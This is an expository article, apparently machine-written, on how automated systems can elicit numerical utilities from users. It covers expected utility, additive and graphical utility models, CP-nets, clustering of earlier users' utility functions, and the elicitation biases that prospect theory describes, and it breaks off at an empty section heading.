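# Asking users of automated systems for numerical utilities, and what happens when they answer in words

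## Why an automated system needs its user's utilities

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions. It matters for any program that acts on someone's behalf without knowing how things will turn out, such as one that must decide how long to keep trying a server that does not answer, or whether to book a cheap flight with a tight connection. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, requires a number for each possible result that expresses how good that result is for the user. Many people cannot supply such numbers or do not want to, though they will readily call a result "good", "fair" or "bad". Since at least the 1990s, researchers in decision theory and artificial intelligence have studied what a system can do with such answers.

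### Outcomes, actions and expected utility

An *outcome* is one complete way things may turn out after the system acts. An *action* is something the system can do, and each action $a$ comes with a probability $P_a(o)$ for every outcome $o$. The *utility* $u(o)$ is a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

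$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,u(o)$$

A system that follows the theory takes the action for which this average is highest.

Chu and Halpern introduce these ideas in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Reliable Message Delivery* with an example in which Alice is due to meet Bob at five and Bob is late. Her only choice is how many minutes to wait. An outcome is a pair of numbers, the minutes she is prepared to wait and the minutes Bob takes to arrive (infinity if he never comes). In the simplest version, meeting Bob adds a fixed amount to Alice's utility, and each minute of waiting subtracts a fixed amount.

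How long Alice should wait for Bob depends on how much the meeting is worth to her, even if the probabilities of his arrival stay the same. Suppose Bob arrives after 10 minutes with probability 0.5, after 40 minutes with probability 0.3, and otherwise not at all, and that each minute of waiting lowers Alice's utility by 1. If the meeting is worth 30 to her, leaving after 10 minutes has expected utility 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5, while waiting up to 40 minutes has 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −1, so she should leave after 10. If the meeting is worth 100, the expected utilities are 40 and 55, so she should stay.

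Alice could also send an assistant with instructions to wait for a fixed time. Chu and Halpern point out that if the assistant makes the trip often, it may make more sense for Alice to give the assistant her utility function, since the assistant will learn how punctual Bob is and can adjust the wait accordingly. A computer application could fill the same role. It can estimate the probabilities by recording when Bob arrives, but it has to learn how much the meeting is worth to Alice from her, either by asking or by watching what she chooses.

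### What the number means

In the standard theory, utilities such as Alice's 30 and 100 are defined by choices among gambles, not as amounts of happiness. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and says that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in their 1944 book on game theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. An analyst offers her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Decision analysts call this a *standard gamble*.

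A system should average these numbers because each one is a chance of the best outcome, and chances combine by averaging. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem written for a computer proof checker, uses the same construction. It defines the utility of an outcome as the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good. Replacing each outcome in a gamble with its equivalent lottery leaves a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the gamble's expected utility. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff becomes a chance of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875 of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The system can then compare two gambles by checking which has the higher chance of the best outcome.

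The argument works for people whose preferences meet four conditions. They can compare any two gambles (completeness). If they like gamble A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C (transitivity). If they rank B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which they prefer (independence).

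Real people break these conditions. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. When those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, many of them switch to the gamble for $2,500. The switch violates independence, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. No assignment of utilities reproduces both choices, so a system serving such a person will get at least one of them wrong whatever numbers it elicits. Completeness is also a strong assumption, since a user who cannot say which of two outcomes is better has no preference between them for the system to elicit.

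Where the conditions do hold, they leave the zero point and the unit of the scale open. One could just as well put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, in which case Bangkok has to go to 4. In general, if $u$ represents someone's preferences among gambles, so does

$$v(o) = \alpha\,u(o) + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and Li proves that every other utility function for the same preferences has this form. The change makes no difference to any decision, because it multiplies every expected utility by $\alpha$ and adds $\beta$, and the highest stays highest. The ratio of differences survives as well: Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale. A utility of 4 on its own carries no information until one knows what two other outcomes score. For the same reason, a system with two users cannot simply add their utilities together. One user's 0-to-1 scale might run from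 misery to delight and the other's from bad to slightly less bad.

The numbers also don't measure how much someone would enjoy an outcome that was certain to happen. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, warned against confusing the two, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept"; *Expected utility* (2002) quotes both. Someone might expect to enjoy Bangkok about half as much as Cardiff, taking Amsterdam as zero. But because she dislikes risk, she might refuse to trade Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam unless the chance of Cardiff was at least 3/4. Asked to rate Bangkok out of ten, she might well say five. A system that used 0.5 as her utility for Bangkok would then choose gambles for her that she would have turned down.

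### Why a ranking is not enough

A ranking of outcomes gives only *ordinal information*, meaning which outcome is better but not how much better. Numbers that only record a ranking can be changed freely as long as their order stays the same, so their averages can't show which gamble is better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

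When each action leads to one known outcome, a system can choose the best action from a ranking of the outcomes alone. Calculating expected utility when outcomes are uncertain also requires *cardinal information*, which describes how large the differences in utility between outcomes are.

### Weighing messages against waiting

The appointment with Bob stands in for a problem in computing. When a database transaction involves several machines, a coordinator needs a "yes" from each before the transaction can go through. If one machine doesn't respond, the coordinator can keep waiting or abort. Protocols typically use the same fixed timeout for every transaction. But transactions differ in importance, and waiting does more harm at some times than at others, so Chu and Halpern argue that a fixed timeout cannot be right in every case. They were writing for designers of distributed systems and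 presented the first version at a conference in that field (Chu and Halpern 1998).

Their main model has a sender and a receiver joined by a link that sometimes loses messages. Either machine may crash. The cost of one run of the system is a weighted sum,

$$\text{cost} = s \times (\text{messages sent}) + w \times (\text{time waited}),$$

where $s$ is the cost of a message and $w$ the cost of waiting for one unit of time. Utility is this cost with a minus sign in front. The two weights take the place of a separate utility for every possible run.

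The best behaviour depends heavily on the weights. In one protocol that Chu and Halpern analyse, the sender transmits only after it has received a *heartbeat*, a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals to signal that it is still running. Lengthening the interval saves messages but keeps the sender waiting longer. For intervals longer than a round trip on the link, their formula for the average cost has one term proportional to $w$ times the interval and another proportional to $s$ divided by the interval. The best interval is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{s/w}$, so if a user minds waiting four times as much, heartbeats should be twice as frequent.

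A system with the wrong cost function can choose an absurd protocol. Suppose both machines will eventually crash. The model stops counting waiting time at the first crash, so a protocol that never sends anything has a finite expected cost. If the cost of messages is high enough and the cost of waiting low enough, that protocol has a lower expected cost than any that tries to deliver the message. Chu and Halpern don't treat this as an objection to decision theory, because if delivery matters to the user, the weighted sum of message and waiting costs was never her cost function. They propose one that grows exponentially with waiting time, and prove that if it grows fast enough, any protocol with finite expected cost almost certainly delivers the message as long as both machines stay up. The designer can't decide which function is right, because cost functions "reflect the user's preferences".

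Asking users for numerical utilities is a good approach, but it demands a lot of them. Suppose one protocol never does anything unsafe but gets stuck 20% of the time, while a rival is unsafe 2% of the time and gets stuck 2% of the time. If getting stuck has utility $-b$, an unsafe run has utility $-x$, and every other outcome has utility 0, the expected utilities are $-0.2b$ and $-0.02b - 0.02x$. The rival is better exactly when $x$ is less than $9b$. Nearly every user could say that an unsafe run is worse than a stuck one, but far fewer could say whether it is nine times worse.

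### Where the numbers are to come from

The first difficulty Chu and Halpern list is where the utilities come from. There can be too many outcomes for anyone to go through one at a time. Users may also be unable or unwilling to assign a real number to an outcome. Someone may be ready to say "good", "fair" or "bad" but not 20.7, and a user who did say 20.7 would still have to say what scores 0 and what scores 100. The system can convert the words into numbers to some extent, but the conversion may not capture what the user meant. The interface through which the system asks is another problem.

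Two further difficulties on the list are that statistics may be too sparse to give reliable probabilities, and that maximizing expected utility may be unwise when the inputs are doubtful. For example, if one action guarantees a utility of 100 and another has an expected utility of 101 with a real chance of 0, a user with little faith in the figures might sensibly take the guaranteed 100. Chu and Halpern regard all the difficulties on the list as directions for research rather than reasons to give up, partly because they expect that in many applications small errors in the numbers will not change the decision.

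A small example, invented for illustration, isolates the difficulty with words. A system has to send a message for its user, and there are three outcomes. The message can arrive promptly, which the user calls good; it can arrive late, which she calls fair; or it can never arrive, which she calls bad. The system has two actions:

| Action | Prompt (good) | Late (fair) | Never (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
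| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Action A might be a slow route that always works, and action B a fast route that loses four messages in ten. Put bad at 0 and good at 1, as the scale allows, and write $f$ for the utility of fair. Then

$$EU(A) = f, \qquad EU(B) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6.$$

The system should choose A if $f$ is above 0.6 and B if it is below. From the user's three words, the system can infer only that $f$ is between 0 and 1, which is not enough to decide between A and B.

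## Large outcome sets and how structure reduces the number of questions

In the message example, the system was missing only one number, the utility of a late delivery. Most decisions have far more outcomes. Flights, for instance, differ in price, duration, departure time and so on. An *attribute* is one such feature by which outcomes differ, and the number of outcomes is the product of the numbers of levels the attributes can take. Ten attributes with five levels each give

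$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

outcomes. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, work they first presented in 1995, count $N-2$ free utilities for $N$ outcomes, because the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The user would still have to supply 9,765,623 numbers.

Even a much smaller set is too large to go through one outcome at a time. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013) describes a decision about prenatal tests with 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers in that field got through about 10 outcomes an hour, so 66 would take more than six hours. At the same rate, covering every combination of ten attributes with five levels each would take over a century of nonstop interviewing.

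### Adding up attributes

The most common shortcut is to score each attribute separately and add up the scores. In an *additive* model, the utility of an outcome $x$ with levels $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, v_i(x_i).$$

The local value $v_i$ runs from 0 for the worst level of attribute $i$ to 1 for the best, and the weight $\lambda_i$ is that attribute's contribution to the total. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes how to use standard gambles to find first the local values and then the weights.

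Suppose flights differ only in price ($200, $300 or $500) and duration (3, 5 or 9 hours). For flights of the same duration, the system first asks what chance of paying $200, with $500 otherwise, is as good as paying $300 for certain. If the user answers 0.7, that is the local value of $300. A similar question about duration might give 5 hours a local value of 0.6. The user doesn't have to think about price and duration at the same time.

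To set the weights, the system asks the user about a $200, 9-hour flight, which has the best price and the worst duration. Suppose she could take that flight for certain, or take a gamble that gives her either the $200, 3-hour flight or the $500, 9-hour flight. What chance of getting the $200, 3-hour flight would make the gamble equally good? If she says 0.4, the weight of price is 0.4. The weights sum to 1 because the best flight has utility 1, so the weight of duration is 0.6. The $300, 5-hour flight then has utility 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

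Three answers have fixed the utilities of all nine flights. With ten attributes of five levels each, the system needs nine free weights, plus three local values for each attribute, since the best and worst levels are already set to 1 and 0. That makes 39 numbers instead of almost ten million.

### When features interact

Adding up the attributes' utilities is correct only if the user doesn't care how the levels of different attributes are combined. Formally, she must be indifferent between any two gambles that match in the probability of each level of each attribute, taken separately. Decision theorists call this *additive independence*.

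A trip that needs both a flight and a hotel room violates it. Suppose having both is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0. One gamble gives an even chance of both or neither, and another gives an even chance of the flight alone or the room alone. Both gambles give the traveller a 50% chance of a flight and a 50% chance of a room, but the first has expected utility 0.5 and the second 0.

The condition can also fail where the attributes are useful separately. Bacchus and Grove give an example in which health and wealth together have utility 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person has an even chance of both or neither, it is 2.5, although the chance of each is still one half. Yet this person always prefers a higher chance of health, whether wealthy or not, and a higher chance of wealth, whether healthy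 or not. These preferences satisfy a weaker condition, *utility independence*, which requires that preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the levels of the others.

If every attribute has that property, the utility function consists of local values plus terms for their interactions. If health and wealth each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the utility in the example is 2 × health + 1 × wealth + 2 × health × wealth. But every combination of attributes may need its own interaction term. Ten five-level attributes can require up to 1,052 numbers, which is far fewer than ten million but still far too many to ask for in an interview.

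Sometimes even the weaker property fails, because which level of an attribute is better can depend on what else happens. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, consider how a woman deciding about prenatal tests values the chance of a future pregnancy. They write that after a miscarriage one can generally assume she would like to conceive again, but that one can't assume this otherwise.

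Braziunas and Boutilier say additive models are by far the most common in practice, but Chajewska and Koller report that researchers who looked for simple additive structure in databases of real people's utilities rarely found it. The popularity of additive models is therefore poor evidence that users' preferences are additive.

### Overlapping groups of attributes

*Generalized additive independence* allows some attributes to interact without requiring a number for every outcome. The designer puts interacting attributes into groups, gives each group its own table, and adds one entry from each table. An attribute can belong to several groups. For example, a traveller may care more about her seat on a long flight, and more about the meal, while price matters separately:

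$$u = u_1(\text{price}) + u_2(\text{seat},\text{duration}) + u_3(\text{duration},\text{meal}).$$

This is correct only if she is indifferent between gambles that give the same chances to each price, each combination of seat and duration, and each combination of duration and meal.

If each of the four attributes has three levels, there are 81 outcomes, and the three tables have 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 entries. Four of these entries are redundant. For each of the three durations, adding an amount to every matching entry in the seat table and subtracting it from every matching entry in the meal table leaves all totals unchanged, as does moving a constant from the price table to another table. That leaves 17 numbers, the count Chajewska and Koller give for groups of this shape. Fixing the zero point and the unit reduces this to 15, compared with 79 for a utility function with no structure and 7 for a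 purely additive one.

The redundancy makes the questions harder to design. Suppose the seat table has 10 for an aisle seat on a short flight and 5 for an aisle seat on a long one. If we subtract 5 from every short-flight entry in that table, add 5 to every long-flight entry, and make the opposite changes in the meal table, the two aisle-seat entries become 5 and 10, but every flight keeps the same utility. A single entry therefore has no meaning of its own, so a system can't ask the user for it directly.

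Braziunas and Boutilier avoid this problem by holding neighbouring attributes at default levels. To compare combinations of seat and duration, the system fixes the meal, which shares a group with duration, and doesn't mention price. For each group, it then needs at most two questions about complete outcomes to put all the tables on one scale. Their test case was a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. Thirteen groups, none with more than five attributes, reduced the model to 378 numbers. But someone has to know the right groups before the questions begin, and Braziunas and Boutilier say that methods for finding them are a priority for further work.

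Bacchus and Grove draw such structure as a graph. In the flight example, seat is linked to duration and duration to meal, while price stands alone. Seat and meal have no direct link because, once the duration is fixed, the traveller doesn't care how they go together. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph in which separation between attributes corresponds exactly to this conditional independence. They based the idea on Bayesian networks, which break a large probability distribution into small tables. Shoham's *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) pursues the same analogy through "utility networks", which use a special case of additive utility that has the same structure as a probability distribution.

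### Rankings that depend on other attributes

A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, uses the same idea without numbers. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) ask the user which other attributes affect her preferences about a given attribute. She then ranks the levels of the given attribute for each combination of levels of those other attributes. Each ranking holds all else equal, which means it compares only outcomes that are identical in every other attribute.

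Their first example is a dinner with soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and she prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These three statements rank all four dinners. From best to worst, they are fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. Her wine preferences order the two fish dinners and the two vegetable dinners. Fish with red ranks above vegetable with red because the wine is the same and she prefers fish soup.

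Finding the best dinner is easy, since the system can choose the soup first and then the wine that suits it. The same procedure works for any number of attributes as long as the dependencies aren't circular. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is harder. If a user says she prefers a low price to a high one and a short flight to a long one, her statements don't determine whether she prefers a cheap long flight to an expensive short one. Even when the statements imply an answer, finding it can take a great deal of computation. The problem is NP-hard, according to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

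Boutilier, Brafman and their co-authors leave risk out of their model. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) introduces UCP-nets, which add risk by replacing each ranking with utilities. Every attribute has a table, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of one entry from each table. A system can then compare any two outcomes and calculate expected utilities.

The dinner example makes the difference concrete. Both columns of invented utilities below agree with the diner's three statements:

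| Dinner | Wine matters little | Wine matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Fish soup, white wine | 6 | 3.5 |
| Fish soup, red wine | 5 | 2 |
| Vegetable soup, red wine | 1 | 1.5 |
| Vegetable soup, white wine | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one restaurant always has fish soup but serves only red wine. Another serves only white wine, and on three nights in ten it runs out of fish soup and serves vegetable soup instead. If wine matters little to her, the first restaurant is worth 5 and the second 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If wine matters more, the first is worth 2 and the second 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45. The CP-net is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which one she should choose.

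UCP-nets can't represent every utility function. The tables must respect the rankings, so moving an attribute to a better level must add at least as much utility as the attributes that depend on it could lose. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give a counterexample in which a user wants two features to match. Having both is worth 9, having neither is worth 8, having only the first is worth 1, and having only the second is worth 2. Her preference about each feature depends on the other, so neither can come first in the network. A designer can merge them into one attribute with four levels, but this requires a larger table.

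All these methods require the user or the designer to settle questions of independence before any decision. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, objects that this takes too long for someone shopping for a laptop, for example. He builds a utility function from whatever statements the user volunteers, such as "colour is five times as important as price". He takes that statement to mean that utility rises five times as fast with improvements in colour as with improvements in price, which constrains the slope of the function. His criterion for success is that the function ranks outcomes as the user's statements do, but a function can meet that criterion and still misrepresent the user's attitude to gambles.

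### Matching a new user to earlier ones

In work first presented in 1998, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues tried to avoid assumptions about independence altogether. They started from the utilities of people who had already completed a full interview, and asked a new user only enough questions to tell which of those people she resembled.

Their application was a simplified decision about prenatal testing for Down's syndrome. A woman can have either of two tests, both or neither, and then decide what to do about the result. The tests can cause a miscarriage, and the risk of the condition rises with the mother's age. The model had 22 outcomes and 18 sensible strategies, such as "take one test, and take the other only if the first is positive". Miriam Kuppermann, a medical researcher, supplied 70 recorded utility functions, and the researchers used the 55 that had no missing values.

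They first needed a measure of how much two utility functions differ. Comparing them outcome by outcome would give rare outcomes the same importance as common ones. They measured instead what a woman would lose by following advice meant for someone else. If $u$ is her utility function, $s_u$ her best strategy and $s_p$ the best strategy for the other person, her loss is

$$EU_u(s_u) - EU_u(s_p).$$

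Researchers usually use *regret* to mean the expected utility lost by taking one action when another would have been better under the user's true utilities. The distance between two utility functions is the average of two regrets, one from acting on the first function when the second is true and the other from acting on the second when the first is true.

A program then put each recorded function in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two closest clusters. From each final cluster it chose a prototype, the function whose best strategy would cause the smallest loss of utility for the other members. It also built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Some questions asked whether one outcome was better than another. The rest were *bound queries*, which ask whether an outcome is better than a gamble that gives the best outcome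 with a stated probability and the worst outcome otherwise. When a new user reaches the end of the tree, the system recommends the best strategy for her cluster's prototype.

Only 4 of the 18 strategies were best for anyone in the database, and they were the same 4 at every age the researchers considered. The tree for teenagers needed at most 6 questions and the tree for 45-year-olds at most 5, whereas a full interview would need values for 22 outcomes. The researchers built trees from part of the data and measured regret on the rest. Regret fell steadily as they added recorded utility functions. It was higher for 45-year-olds, probably because miscarriage and Down's syndrome are more likely at that age, so small differences in utility change the best strategy more often.

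These results are promising, but they come from only 55 utility functions, so a fifth strategy could easily be best for some women outside the sample. The method also assumes that new users come from the same population as the recorded ones. The researchers named a test on a larger database as the most important next step. Chajewska and Koller later combined clusters with additive structure, using a program that learns each cluster's own grouping of attributes from the data.

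Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, suggest a less committal use of earlier users, which is to take the closest one's preferences as defaults and continue asking questions. They measure distance by the probability that two people would rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, extend the measure to gambles and apply it to 44 students who had each answered 42 questions about how long they would live. Unlike regret, this measure counts a disagreement that would barely harm the user as heavily as one that would harm her a great deal.

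### The cost of a wrong assumption

A system that wrongly assumes additive independence can rank outcomes in the wrong order even if the user answers every question accurately. On a 0-to-1 scale, the utilities in the health and wealth example are 1 for both, 0.4 for health alone, 0.2 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. Suppose the system asks only about health alone, and the user answers 0.4. Since additive weights sum to 1, the system infers 0.6 for wealth alone and ranks it above health alone, which reverses the user's preference. Asking about wealth alone would reveal the mistake, because 0.4 and 0.2 don't add up to 1, but the additive model is meant to let the system skip that question.

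Leaving out a dependence in a CP-net causes similar problems. If the net for the dinner doesn't link wine to soup, and the diner was thinking of fish soup when she said she preferred white wine, the system will order white with vegetable soup too.

With clusters, the system uses utilities that are accurate for a prototype but may not match the user's own. Of the two routes for sending a message, the slow, reliable one has expected utility $f$ and the fast, unreliable one has 0.6. A user whose own $f$ is 0.5 should get the fast route. If a few yes-or-no answers place her in a cluster whose prototype has $f$ = 0.8, the system will choose the slow route, and her regret will be 0.1. The system calculates that the slow route is better by 0.2, so nothing in the calculation suggests that the choice is doubtful. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues propose calculating the largest regret that any utility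 function consistent with the user's answers could produce, and asking more questions when it is too high.

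## Why users give unreliable numbers, or none

Additive models, graphs and clusters reduce the number of questions a system has to ask, but the user still has to answer the rest accurately. In the example with two routes for a message, the choice depended on one number, the utility $f$ of a late delivery. The slow route was better if $f$ was above 0.6, and the fast one if it was below. Suppose "late" means two hours late. Even for this one number, the user's answer can depend on how the system asks.

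### Three ways to ask for a utility

In *direct rating*, the system puts the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0, and the user rates the others in between. If she gives the late delivery 55, the system sets $f$ = 0.55. This is easy, but her rating may not equal her utility, as with the holiday in Bangkok that she rated five out of ten. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that direct rating has no theoretical justification, even for someone who follows expected utility theory perfectly.

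The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is a certain outcome that the user considers as good as the gamble. Suppose prompt delivery has utility 1 and no delivery has utility 0. The system might ask what delay would be as good as an even chance of prompt delivery or no delivery. If the user says five hours, a five-hour delay has utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The system then asks what delay would be as good as an even chance of prompt delivery or a five-hour delay. If she says two hours, a two-hour delay has utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

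In the standard gamble, the outcome stays fixed and the user supplies the probability. For example, she states what chance of prompt delivery, with no delivery otherwise, is as good as a message certain to arrive two hours late. If she says 0.75, then $f$ = 0.75.

If a user meets the four conditions of expected utility theory and makes no mistakes, the certainty equivalent and the standard gamble must give the same utility, but her rating may differ from both. In this example, a system would choose the fast route if it used her rating and the slow route if it used either of the other methods.

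### Bound queries and repeated halving

One answer to a standard gamble gives an exact utility, but few people can tell whether a risk becomes acceptable at a chance of 0.72 or 0.78. Hui and Boutilier (2008) wanted utilities for software that suggests shortcuts to its users. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, they call standard gamble questions "practically impossible to answer with confidence". They recommend bound queries instead, in which the system states the probability and the user only has to say which option she prefers.

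Suppose a user's $f$ is 0.7. The system first asks her to choose between the late message and a gamble with a 0.5 chance of prompt delivery and no delivery otherwise. She prefers the late message, so $f$ is at least 0.5. At 0.75 she prefers the gamble, so $f$ is at most 0.75. At 0.625 she prefers the late message again, which leaves a range from 0.625 to 0.75. As Kreinovich explains in *Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, each answer halves the range, so after $k$ answers it is $2^{-k}$ wide. Seven answers make it narrower than 0.01.

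The system can often stop much earlier. The choice between the two routes depends only on whether $f$ is above 0.6, and a single bound query with a probability of 0.6 determines that.

As the range narrows, the gamble and the certain outcome become almost equally good, and Hui and Boutilier warn that the questions become hard again. Mistakes are also permanent, because simple halving never goes back to a range it has ruled out. If the user with $f$ = 0.7 accidentally chooses the gamble at 0.5, the system will conclude that $f$ is below 0.5, and her later answers cannot correct it.

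### Methods that should agree but don't

Hershey and Schoemaker tested whether certainty equivalents and standard gambles agree in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). They asked people one kind of question and later used the answers to construct questions of the other kind. For example, someone might say that $40 for certain is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. When asked later what chance of $100 is as good as $40, they should say one half. Even someone who misjudges probabilities should pass this test if they misjudge them the same way both times.

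Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of asking, and found serious inconsistencies in every one that random error could not explain. According to the summary in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), standard gambles gave systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalents.

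A year later, McCord and de Neufville's *Lottery Equivalents* listed further problems with the usual methods. The utilities depend on the probability in the question, so asking the same client about even chances and about chances of one in four can produce different utilities. Using one answer in the next question, as in the two-step certainty equivalent above, passes on any bias in the first answer and can magnify it. McCord and de Neufville proposed comparing gambles with other gambles, so that neither option is certain.

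Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues compared five methods, including some of this kind. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart, with a different method in each. The questions concerned a health problem that involved moderate pain and some difficulty in walking and washing. In the standard gamble, participants compared living a given number of years with the problem to a gamble between the same number of years in full health and death. They said what chance of full health would make the two options equally good. If the years in full health have utility 1 and death has utility 0, that chance is the utility of the years with the problem.

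In a later session, both options were gambles, with death as the other possible outcome. Participants gave the chance of 24 years in full health that they found as good as a 35% chance of 24 years with the health problem. The median answer was 17%, so $0.35u = 0.17$ and the utility is about 0.49. The standard gamble had given 0.68 for the same outcome.

In the certainty equivalent session, the researchers took each participant's probability from the standard gamble and asked how many years with the problem were as good as that gamble. The answers should have matched the original number of years, but they were consistently higher:

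| Original years with the problem | Utility from the standard gamble | Utility from comparing two gambles | Years given as the certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 17 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 27 |
| 38 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 42 |

These differences are large enough to change medical advice. If an operation restores full health 60% of the time and otherwise kills the patient, someone facing 24 years with the problem would be advised to refuse it at a utility of 0.68 but to have it at 0.49.

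### Probability weighting and loss aversion

*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, offers two explanations. The first is that people don't treat probabilities at face value. They tend to overweight small ones and underweight medium and large ones. A common formula for the weight of a probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

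Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With $\gamma = 0.61$, a probability of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.19, and a probability of 0.5 has a weight of about 0.42.

Probability weighting explains why certainty equivalents depend on the probability in the question. Suppose someone weights probabilities in this way and sees every result as a gain. If an analyst asks for his certainty equivalent of an even chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, he will name something with utility 0.42, but the analyst will record its utility as 0.5, which is too high. If the chance of the best outcome is one in ten, he will name something with utility 0.19, but the analyst will record 0.1, which is too low.

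But probability weighting alone can't explain why the person who valued an even chance of $100 at $40 fails the return test. If he gives one half the same weight in both questions, his answers should still match. Hershey and Schoemaker suggest that he changes his point of comparison. In a standard gamble the certain outcome is fixed, so he thinks of it as something he already has. The good result of the gamble then looks like a gain and the bad result like a loss. The second part of the explanation is *loss aversion*: people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so he demands a higher chance of winning before he accepts the gamble.

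The theory also provides a way to correct the answer. Let $u$ be the utility of the certain outcome, with the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. Winning the gamble gains $1-u$ and losing it costs $u$. If losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains, the person is indifferent when

$$w^{+}(p)\,(1-u) = \lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)\,u,$$

where $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ are the weights for gains and losses. Solving for $u$ gives

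$$u = \frac{w^{+}(p)}{w^{+}(p) + \lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)}.$$

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of $\lambda$ was 2.25. If a user answers 0.7 in the standard gamble about the late message, the weights are about 0.53 for the gain and 0.33 for the loss, so her corrected utility is about 0.42. The correction changes the system's choice from the slow route to the fast one.

In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, 2001), corrections like this removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents. The correction did less well in Murcia, where between four and seven of the ten pairwise comparisons between methods still showed significant differences when Tversky and Kahneman's values were used. Values fitted to the Murcia data reduced this to between one and four, but a system would need many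 answers from its users to fit such values.

The cause of the discrepancies is also uncertain. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility described choices well when no option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of their subjects. Their data contradicted prospect theory's account of probability weighting, and the simplest explanation that fit was a direct preference for certainty. Several researchers have argued that loss aversion disappears when little is at stake, but Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that this research may have confused loss aversion with other effects. Whatever the cause, the Murcia results and Andreoni and Sprenger's both suggest that a system should avoid questions in which one option is certain.

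It is also unclear whether a system is entitled to correct a user's answer. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend expected utility as the standard for good decisions and treat departures from it as bias. They would use corrected utilities when they can't discuss the inconsistencies with the person. But a user who says 0.7 may really want to avoid the disappointment of losing a message that was certain to arrive. If so, a system that replaces her answer with 0.42 will take risks she doesn't want.

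### The trade-off method

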